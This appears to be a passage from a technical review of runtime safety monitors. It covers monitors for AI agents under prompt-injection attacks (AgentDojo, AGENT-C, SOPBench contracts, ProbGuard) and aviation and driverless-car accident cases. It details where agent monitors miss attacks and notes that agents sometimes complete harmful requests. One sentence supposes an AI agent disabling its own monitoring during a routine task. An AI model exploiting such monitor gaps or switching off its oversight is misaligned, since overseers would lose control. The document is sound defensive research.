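The timing of the first alarm was as follows.

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
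|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% (1,012) | 11.8% (57) |
| Only at that call | 17.7% (342) | 61.5% (297) |
| Never | 29.9% (577) | 26.7% (129) |

(In seven STAC chains, the alarm came early but no condition fired at the final call, so the figure of 347 leaves them out.)

Early alarms in AgentDojo had a median lead of one tool call. A person needs that lead to read the alarm and react, but a monitor that can hold a call doesn't, so the first two rows are equally good for blocking. Some early alarms may also not concern the attack, because the conditions fire on any risky action without a recorded approval. In a banking run, for example, the first alarm may be for a payment the user wanted, made before the attacker's payment.

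### Why the conditions fired so often

Kekatos and colleagues trace the false alarms to the recordings. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, and neither collection has timestamps. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, and a simple list of risky words would give the same verdicts. The monitors did not cause the false alarms, since VeriMon, DejaVu and the researchers' own program flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly.

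Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, which states the task. The user has no chance to respond to a proposed action, so a better log parser would not recover the approvals. STAC averages 2.61 user messages per chain, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 chains.

Approvals do occur where the set-up allows them. In τ-bench, simulated customers talk to a service agent whose policy requires it to get confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs, the customer explicitly gives permission before such a change. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

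The alarms on harmless runs came from a flaw in the condition, which does not count the user's original request as permission. If a user writes "pay this bill" and the agent pays it, the monitor correctly reports that no separate approval followed the request.

Errors in translating tool names to events also affected the results. The first version treated any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement and therefore as an approval, so inviting a user to Slack counted as approval for everything that followed. Correcting this and a similar error with read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. The keywords classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools correctly. With the hand labels, detection would have been 79.9%, but the conditions would have flagged 43.9% of harmless runs.

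### Using the history that exists

The recordings do contain some useful history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whom the user has paid before. In the attack, the account number appears only in the text of an email. A more precise condition can distinguish the two:

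for every payee p, always (transfer(p) → once known(p)).

In the banking tasks, this condition for transfers cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. In the office tasks, a similar condition for email recipients cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 15.2% to 10.9%, and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

These figures rest on only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 office runs, so the researchers also pooled runs from all the models. The new conditions removed alarms in 75 of 700 harmless banking runs (10.7 percentage points) and 37 of 1,376 office runs (2.7 points), and added none. The researchers report extremely small p-values for this difference, but the new conditions flag only some of the calls that the old ones flagged, so they couldn't have added alarms. The size of the reduction therefore matters more than its statistical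 significance.

More precise conditions also depend more on the log. A log that an attacker can write to is not reliable evidence, so a monitor has to take facts such as "known payee" from a source the attacker doesn't control.

### Monitors that block calls

Several research groups have tested monitors that intervene while the agent is running. The simplest, AgentSpec, uses rules that each have a trigger (such as "before a transfer"), a check and a response. The monitor can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action or telling the model to reconsider. Most of the rules look only at the current call and state.

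Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent, including simulated household robots and a driving system, and the checks took milliseconds. The rules eliminated the robots' hazardous actions in all ten categories tested, but the share of safe tasks the robots completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented violations by the driving system in all eight scenarios.

When a programming agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two types of bug that the agent had been told to write but, on inspection, had not. The researchers examined the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. These counts are less clear-cut than the abstract's report that the rules stopped unsafe code in over 90% of cases. The rules were also written with the list of risks at hand. Rules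 that a language model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

AGENT-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, checks each proposed call against the whole trace. It translates the policy and the trace into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether the formula can be true. AGENT-C rejects the call if it would complete a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of the trace could satisfy the policy. The model then has to generate a different call. AGENT-C can return an open-weight model to the start of the rejected call and steer it away from that call, but it has to prompt a commercial model again.

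The tests used the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. "Within policy" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Policy obeyed: alone | With AGENT-C | Tasks completed within policy: alone | With AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
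| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail tasks. With AGENT-C, no model carried out any harmful requests.

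The 100% result is close to guaranteed because the tests measure obedience to the same policy that AGENT-C enforces. It confirms that the program works as designed, but not that the policy is complete. The task figures are more informative because they show that the agent could usually find a permitted way to complete the task after a rejection. Part of the gain in those figures comes from the scoring, though, since a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure.

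Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with the monitor, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a monitor. When Kamath and colleagues translated the same policies into AgentSpec rules, the model complied with them in 84.1% of retail tasks and 79.3% of airline tasks. The completion rate for airline tasks was slightly higher with AgentSpec, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

### Contracts for an agent

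Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee may be that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, the monitor's report identifies the failed assumption instead of attributing the failure to the agent. A language model helps write the contracts, and people review them before use. At runtime, the monitor updates a small formula at each call, so the computation per call does not grow with the length of the trace.

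The live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. The agent must refuse some of the tasks. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven areas.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure or monitor | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
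| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model also prevented most forbidden tasks, but they prevented many permitted ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still prevented 98%. The contracts made this weaker agent safer, but it completed only 68% of permitted tasks under them.

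Contracts can also require a later action, such as a confirmation message after each refund. As with the rule that the robot eventually docks, no unfinished trace can violate this requirement. But once the agent's session ends, a missing confirmation is a definite violation. Before the session closes, the monitor reminds the agent of every outstanding action, though it can't make the agent carry them out.

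### Predicting danger

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) is designed to intervene before the agent proposes a forbidden action. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation followed another in earlier runs. These counts are used to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next situation depends only on the present one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will remain safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

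Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent has left a lit stove and must return within ten minutes. In each step, it returns with probability 0.6, stays away with probability 0.3 and exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. Its chance r of returning in time satisfies

r = 0.6 + 0.3r,

so r is about 0.86. The monitor would intervene with a threshold of 0.9 but not with one of 0.8.

In driving simulations, Wang and Wei report warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. This is the maximum, and typical warnings may be shorter. For household agents, responding to a warning by prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6% but left more tasks unfinished. The calculation took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents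 and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

The Markov chain keeps only the information in its yes-or-no facts. If none of them records how long the stove has been unattended, the monitor treats one minute and nine minutes the same. The chain's probabilities come from earlier runs, so they can be wrong once the agent's model or tasks change.

### Two monitors with different views

Ferrando used AgenticRV, the software behind his two formal results on what a monitor must observe and when blocking prevents harm, to test two monitors together on an agent that responds to incidents in a computer system. One monitor checks the order of events. It requires a repair to have an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three, and it forbids the agent from sending a report marked as secret. The other monitor checks the report's destination against a list and searches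 its text for a secret key.

The test consisted of seven scripted sequences with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Order of events only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report contents only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The first monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The second missed a repair without approval and one with an outdated approval. Ferrando wrote both the rules and the sequences, so the result shows that the two monitors complement each other, but not how often either would fail in practice. He also ran four scenarios once each with a small language model, and the monitor blocked the requests it was meant to block.

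The surrounding software took about 0.30 milliseconds per guarded call without monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These times exclude the monitors' own computation, because the test used monitors that returned a result immediately.

### Why replay and live results differ

The live systems have far better results than the five generic conditions, but much of the difference is not due to running live. Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, using rules about which recipients and other targets are legitimate for each task. Under AgentDojo's main attack, the rules reduced the attack's success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, so they stopped about 77% of the attacks that had succeeded. The agent completed 71.8% of the harmless tasks with the rules and 72.6% without them.

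The generic conditions had flagged a similar share of attacks (70.1%), though over a wider set of attack types, so the main benefit of task-specific rules was fewer false alarms. However, Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which gave the monitor advance information that few operators would have about what each task should change.

In R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, the generic conditions flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that most of the danger lies in the content of messages, where rules about the sequence of calls can't detect it. But contracts based on R-Judge's own list of risks found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Contracts can also search for patterns in what the agent reads and writes, so fixed rules can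 detect more than the generic conditions did.

Live systems can also collect evidence that old recordings lack. AGENT-C can check the shop's database to see whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer. Kamath and colleagues also gave the agent a tool that records the user's approval in the trace. This fills the gap in the AgentDojo logs, but the agent calls the tool itself. If the model misinterprets the conversation and calls the tool too early, the trace contains an approval that the user never gave. Ferrando has separate application code validate each approval instead of relying on the model.

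The text of a programming agent's command doesn't show everything the command does, because a single line can start a script that reads and sends any number of files. The monitor by Sistla and colleagues therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes which files and network connections it uses. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows all of them. In two sets of tests, the monitor blocked every attack within its scope and flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks through channels the monitor doesn't trace, such as background services, and attacks that are harmful only in their meaning.

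Third, a live agent can respond to a block. A replay is accurate only up to the first blocked call, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. Xiao and colleagues count a blocked task as failed and a blocked attack as stopped, but a live agent might have asked for approval and finished the task, or tried another way to carry out the attack. Replay can therefore underestimate usefulness and overestimate safety.

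In the live tests, some agents recovered after being blocked and others didn't. With AGENT-C, rejected agents often found a permitted route. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the block message, although it was free to. ProbGuard can halt an agent or make it reconsider, and agents that only had to reconsider behaved unsafely more often than agents that were halted.

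Xiao and colleagues also tested the same contracts on SOPBench both live and on recorded runs, which allows a more direct comparison. In the recordings of 23 models, the contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, and for 19 of the models they flagged fewer than 1% of the safe ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe recorded runs but prevented 98% of forbidden tasks live. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to situations that the contracts don't cover. Those gaps should also have appeared live, so the two tests probably differ in their tasks or in what they count as unsafe, and the 98% may not hold for other tasks.

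## Operating records and accident reports

Operating records and accident reports show how monitors handle dangers that researchers did not choose, unlike experiments that inject faults or replay attacks. Some monitors have flown for years, and investigators have examined accidents in which a monitor gave no warning, was switched off or was wrong.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. It prevents crashes in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to the *Auto GCAS* page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

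The trigger depends on where the aircraft would go if it began to pull up now, not on where it will go if nothing changes. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, describe the usual design, which repeats these steps:

1. Read the aircraft's position and motion from GPS and other sensors.
2. Calculate the path of an escape manoeuvre that starts immediately.
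3. Compare this path with a digital terrain map, adding a safety buffer above the ground.
4. If the path clears the buffer, leave the pilot in control. If it touches the buffer, take over and fly the manoeuvre.
5. Give control back once the aircraft is clear.

This is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the untrusted controller and the system simulates its fallback manoeuvre in every cycle. On the F-16, the fallback is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and the pilot can override it.

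Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed.

A safety system can intervene with little time to spare. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) describes an F-22 that dived towards the Pacific in March 2021 while its pilot was looking for another aircraft. AGCAS took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and a speed of about 800 mph. If the jet was moving in the direction its nose pointed, it was losing about 785 feet a second and would have hit the water in under six seconds. AGCAS completed the recovery at 1,730 feet, after losing 2,790 feet. By this rough estimate, starting the recovery little more than two seconds later would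 have been too late.

### Why false alarms rank above protection

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and hold close formation without unnecessary interventions.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

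The system's purpose comes last because pilots don't keep a monitor that bothers them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, point out that pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too easily, and that light aircraft with such warnings installed still hit the ground. Suppose one monitor would prevent 99% of crashes but half of all pilots switch it off, while another would prevent 90% and every pilot leaves it on. Across the fleet, the first would prevent about 50% of crashes and the second 90%.

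The second requirement therefore means that the system should intervene as late as possible. A fighter can wait a long time because it can pull up hard. Autopilots in light aircraft generally stay below 2 g, so they need another way to avoid early interventions. The light-aircraft system that Hook and colleagues studied calculates three escape paths: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It takes over only when the last available path is about to become unavailable, and then flies that path.

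The first requirement exists because a safety system can cause accidents of its own. LeClair and colleagues draw this lesson from the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. To weigh harm against benefit, they use a risk ratio:

R = (collisions outside the system's design + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system.

In a hypothetical case where 100 collisions would occur without the system, R is 0.17 if 10 are outside the system's design, it fails to prevent 5 and it causes 2. One sentence in their text inverts the ratio, but the formula is correct. The ratio counts a collision the system causes the same as one it fails to prevent. LeClair and colleagues argue that regulators should treat them differently, and they set a stricter limit for interventions that create a danger than for failures to remove one.

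### Counting the saves

Sources disagree on how many aircraft Auto GCAS has saved. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In April 2022, The Aviationist reported the Air Force's count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the F-22 cases as definite. In another F-22 case, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the pilot heard the warning and recovered before the system took over, so the warning worked but automatic recovery was not tested.

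Even a clear case requires judging what would have happened without the system. The unconscious student's instructor could not tell at first whether the system or the student had pulled the jet up. The recording showed that the system had started the recovery, although Lockheed Martin adds that the student woke during it and pulled harder himself. NASA at one point listed ten saved F-16 pilots "and one more pending review".

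The Air Force had expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, according to Airman Magazine. The number of lives credited to the system passed that within eight years. The totals alone cannot show whether the forecast was too low or some of the credited pilots would have recovered anyway. But it is hard to argue that a pilot in a case like the student's would have recovered without the system, and a dozen such cases are better evidence of benefit than most runtime monitors have.

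### The same idea in light aircraft

Light aircraft have no automatic system of this kind, though Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that such a system could save up to 110 lives a year in the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored research on adapting the idea, and two of the resulting studies give rather different assessments of the same NASA software.

LeClair and colleagues report a flight trial of 53 sorties and 61.3 hours. NASA's software could command the aircraft's commercially available autopilot and autothrottle. The software kept the aircraft clear of terrain when the pilots recreated real accidents, and unwanted interventions were rare in cruise, at low level and around airports. The trial also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

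Hook and colleagues tested the system in more than 60,000 simulated situations, where it prevented 98.5% of ground collisions. To check for false alarms, they then ran it on the recorded tracks of ordinary Cessna 172 flights from the first four months of 2021.

| Replay of ordinary flights | |
|---|---|
| Flight segments | 8,241 |
| Hours flown | 3,377 |
| Activations | 6,757 |
| Segments with at least one activation | 34% |

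The replay produced two activations an hour. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of no more than one unnecessary activation per 1,000 hours of cruise flight at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most of the activations in the replay happened near runways. Student pilots practising repeated landings set off many of them. An automatic pull-up during a landing could endanger the aircraft, so these activations are a problem for the first requirement as well as the second.

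The replay overstates the problem somewhat, partly because Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct the aircraft's attitude from positions broadcast about once a second, without wind data. Some activations came from faulty position data, and others were justified, such as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from a runway. But even a large correction would leave far too many activations. The trial's test pilots may have flown fewer of the landings that trigger them.

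The software already suppresses activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month of data, this reduced the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34%. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside a rectangle, so Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing them within a set distance of the runway instead. But the aircraft would have no protection inside this larger zone, where approaches bring it close to the ground.

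### An emergency landing with both pilots conscious

Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies a light or business aircraft to a suitable airport and lands it when the pilot can't. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft began an automatic descent, and Autoland engaged by itself. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on the radio and landed the aircraft near Denver.

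The pilots were not incapacitated. They had put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on because the situation was complex. Autoland cannot observe whether a pilot is conscious, so it infers incapacitation from indirect signs such as low cabin pressure followed by a sustained automatic descent. In this case the inference was wrong, but the response was still safe.

The mistake matters because the safety case Garmin used to obtain approval assumed that nobody on board could fly, so the realistic alternative to Autoland was a crash. On that basis, regulators accepted lower reliability than they require of automatic landing systems in airliners. With two able pilots on board, the alternative is a landing by hand, and the same reliability may not be good enough. The design also limits what a conscious crew can do. Autoland can't break off a landing and try again, and one of the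 pilots said on the radio that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Garmin is now reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA said it was investigating.

### A failed sensor that came back

*In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), by the Australian accident investigator ATSB, covers the Boeing 777 incident of August 2005. It places a restart between the failures of two accelerometers, whereas Rushby's short account describes a restart with two faulty accelerometers.

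| Date | Event | Response of the motion-sensing unit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | accelerometer 5 fails and gives high false values | stops using it and logs a fault |
| Later restarts | power goes off and on | start-up software does not check the stored fault |
| 1 August 2005 | accelerometer 6 fails during the climb | stops using 6 and starts using 5 again |

The aircraft pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet while its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The crew saw simultaneous warnings that it was flying too fast and too slow. They returned safely to Perth.

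This order of events weakens Rushby's argument that direct monitoring was not feasible. Recognising a faulty accelerometer is hard in general, but the unit had recognised this one four years earlier. The missing rule was that it must not use a sensor that has failed and that nobody has repaired:

for every sensor k, always (use(k) → (¬fail(k) S repair(k))).

This rule has the same form as condition C for the warehouse robot, with a failure in place of the tool change and a repair in place of the inspection. Both rules depend on a single bit that a restart must not erase. In hindsight, a separate monitor with its own permanent memory could have caught the violation. The certification tests never included this sequence of failure, restart and second failure.

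One runtime check, in which the flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from an independent backup, did reduce the first pitch-up. Boeing had kept this comparison even though analysis during development indicated that such false values could not occur and that the comparison was unnecessary.

Maintenance staff also had a warning, because the aircraft had been logging an internal fault in the sensor unit. The unit tolerated faults, and the rules did not require a replacement while enough spare sensors remained, so a dangerous fault could stay in it for four years. Boeing told the investigators that operators based replacement decisions at that stage on economics, not safety.

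### Eight hours without a fuel warning

In the Airbus A340 emergency of February 2005, the crew never received useful information that existed. FlightGlobal reports that automatic fuel flow from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight, and the first engine lost power about eight hours later. The pilots initially suspected a leak. They realised that fuel was not moving between the tanks only when a second engine began to fail.

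The aircraft had a second source of low-fuel warnings for such a case. AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), by the British accident investigator, explains why it stayed silent. The warning computer used the second source only if both fuel computers had failed, and its logic concluded that at least one was still working. In simplified form, the rule was

low fuel and both fuel computers failed → warn the crew.

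The second condition was meant to determine which source to trust, but it also switched off the warning when the crew needed it. A recommendation in the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* calls for low-fuel warnings that are independent of the fuel control and measurement systems.

Rushby suggests a different check, which requires the pumps to run at least once an hour, a deadline like the docking robot's. A monitor for this rule might have raised the alarm about four hours into the flight, seven hours before the engine failed. It would have to observe the pumps or the tanks, because the fuel computer was issuing the right commands. The hourly limit is only an example and would have to fit the aircraft's normal fuel schedule to avoid false alarms.

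### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one human operator on board. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reconstructed what the car's software computed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
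| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. The NTSB also wrote that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," as quoted in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*.

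The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and plan another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. No alert sounded when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. When the delay ended, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

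The one-second delay has become the best-known detail, but the NTSB's figures suggest that the late prediction mattered more. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was almost 50 m from the pedestrian and could have stopped in about 42 m within those limits. At 1.2 seconds, it had little more than 20 m. Braking at once within the same limits would still have meant a collision at about 35 mph. Without the limit on build-up, the speed would have been roughly 20 mph. (These are estimates from the recorded speeds, and they ignore the pedestrian's own movement.)

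Auto GCAS also delays its response to avoid false alarms, but it waits only while an escape is still possible. Uber's delay began after the emergency had started and ran regardless of how much time was left.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Streetsblog SF (2019) reports that Uber confirmed it had turned off the automatic braking because it was incompatible with Uber's own system. The remaining safeguard was the operator. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber had cameras to check on operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

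After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Transport Topics, Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own assessment and covers only this crash, so it doesn't show how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

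### Responses that caused the harm

In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three motion-sensing units began sending false values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the flight computers responded to false readings of the angle between wing and airflow by pitching the aircraft down, although it had been flying normally. The sudden descent injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

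A driverless Cruise car made a comparable mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. Its collision software classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise described the misclassification in its recall notice that November and changed the software so that the car stays stopped after this kind of collision.

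Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car standing in traffic is dangerous too. But a car that wrongly moves may drag somebody, which is far worse than blocking a lane by wrongly staying put. When the software can't locate a person the car has just hit, standing still is the better default. In this case, the car had already reached a safe state by stopping, but the fallback made it move again.

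A warehouse robot could fail in the same way if it stopped because it had touched somebody and its recovery program then drove it to a parking place. It would satisfy condition B as long as it stayed below 0.3 m/s.

### Four ways to fail

These cases involve four kinds of failure, and most accidents combine at least two.

| Failure | Examples | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | Uber's path prediction had no provision for jaywalkers; the A340's warning required both fuel computers to fail | review the rule against cases that its designers excluded |
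| Unobserved state | the 777's start-up software did not check a stored fault; Cruise's software lost track of the woman | keep the evidence through restarts and reclassification |
| Monitor switched off | Uber disabled the Volvo's braking and suspended its own for a second | treat a disabled monitor as a reason not to drive |
| Harmful response | the Qantas flight computers pitched down; the Cruise car pulled over | require stronger evidence before leaving a safe state |

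One failure can also cause another. Uber suspended braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the Cruise car moved because it had not detected the person. Classifying a case only by its last error would therefore hide the remedy that might have worked earliest.

An AI agent that can change system settings could disable its own monitoring while carrying out a routine instruction, even if the monitor's owner never decided to switch it off.

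Outward behaviour alone may not be enough to classify a failure. Suppose a driverless car enters a stretch of road closed for construction. If the car failed to detect the closure, the state was unobserved, but if it detected the barriers and treated them as obstacles to drive around, the condition was wrong. A monitor that checks only distances and speeds would not flag either failure.

### What the records leave out

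A list of saves includes only the occasions when the monitor worked, not how often Auto GCAS intervened needlessly, how often pilots overrode it or how many hours they flew with it. Missing flying hours have misled the Air Force before. When Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the halted programme in 2003, he found that the accident study he had received contained no flying hours, so nobody could calculate rates from it. He told Airman Magazine that the pattern became clear once he added them, and his findings helped revive the programme.

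Short records also can't rule out high failure rates. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n.

| Record | Highest failure rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 1,670 automatic pull-ups in Auto GCAS tests, no failures | 1 in 560 |
| 61.3 hours in the light aircraft, even if no activation had been unnecessary | 1 per 20 hours |
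| One emergency landing by Autoland, successful | 95% |

The last figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation doesn't work for a single trial. Testing the goal of one unnecessary activation per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours with no unnecessary activations. For activations that create a risk of collision in cruise, LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one per 100,000 hours, which would take 300,000 hours to test. They conclude that flight tests can't establish such rates and that designers also need large numbers of simulations. For those simulations, designers again face the problem of choosing realistic dangers.

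Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators look closely at a fault only after it has caused or nearly caused damage. The manufacturer of the 777's sensor units found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had produced false output. The incident alone could not have shown how often a double failure is harmless. Most of the other accidents have no comparable figure. Nobody knows how often Uber's software lost a pedestrian's tracking history on an empty road, or how often a Cruise car misjudged an impact that injured nobody.

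Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published analyses in which its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Even with large totals, these results are evidence about the whole car, including its planning, perception and choice of roads, and don't separate out what the runtime monitors contributed.
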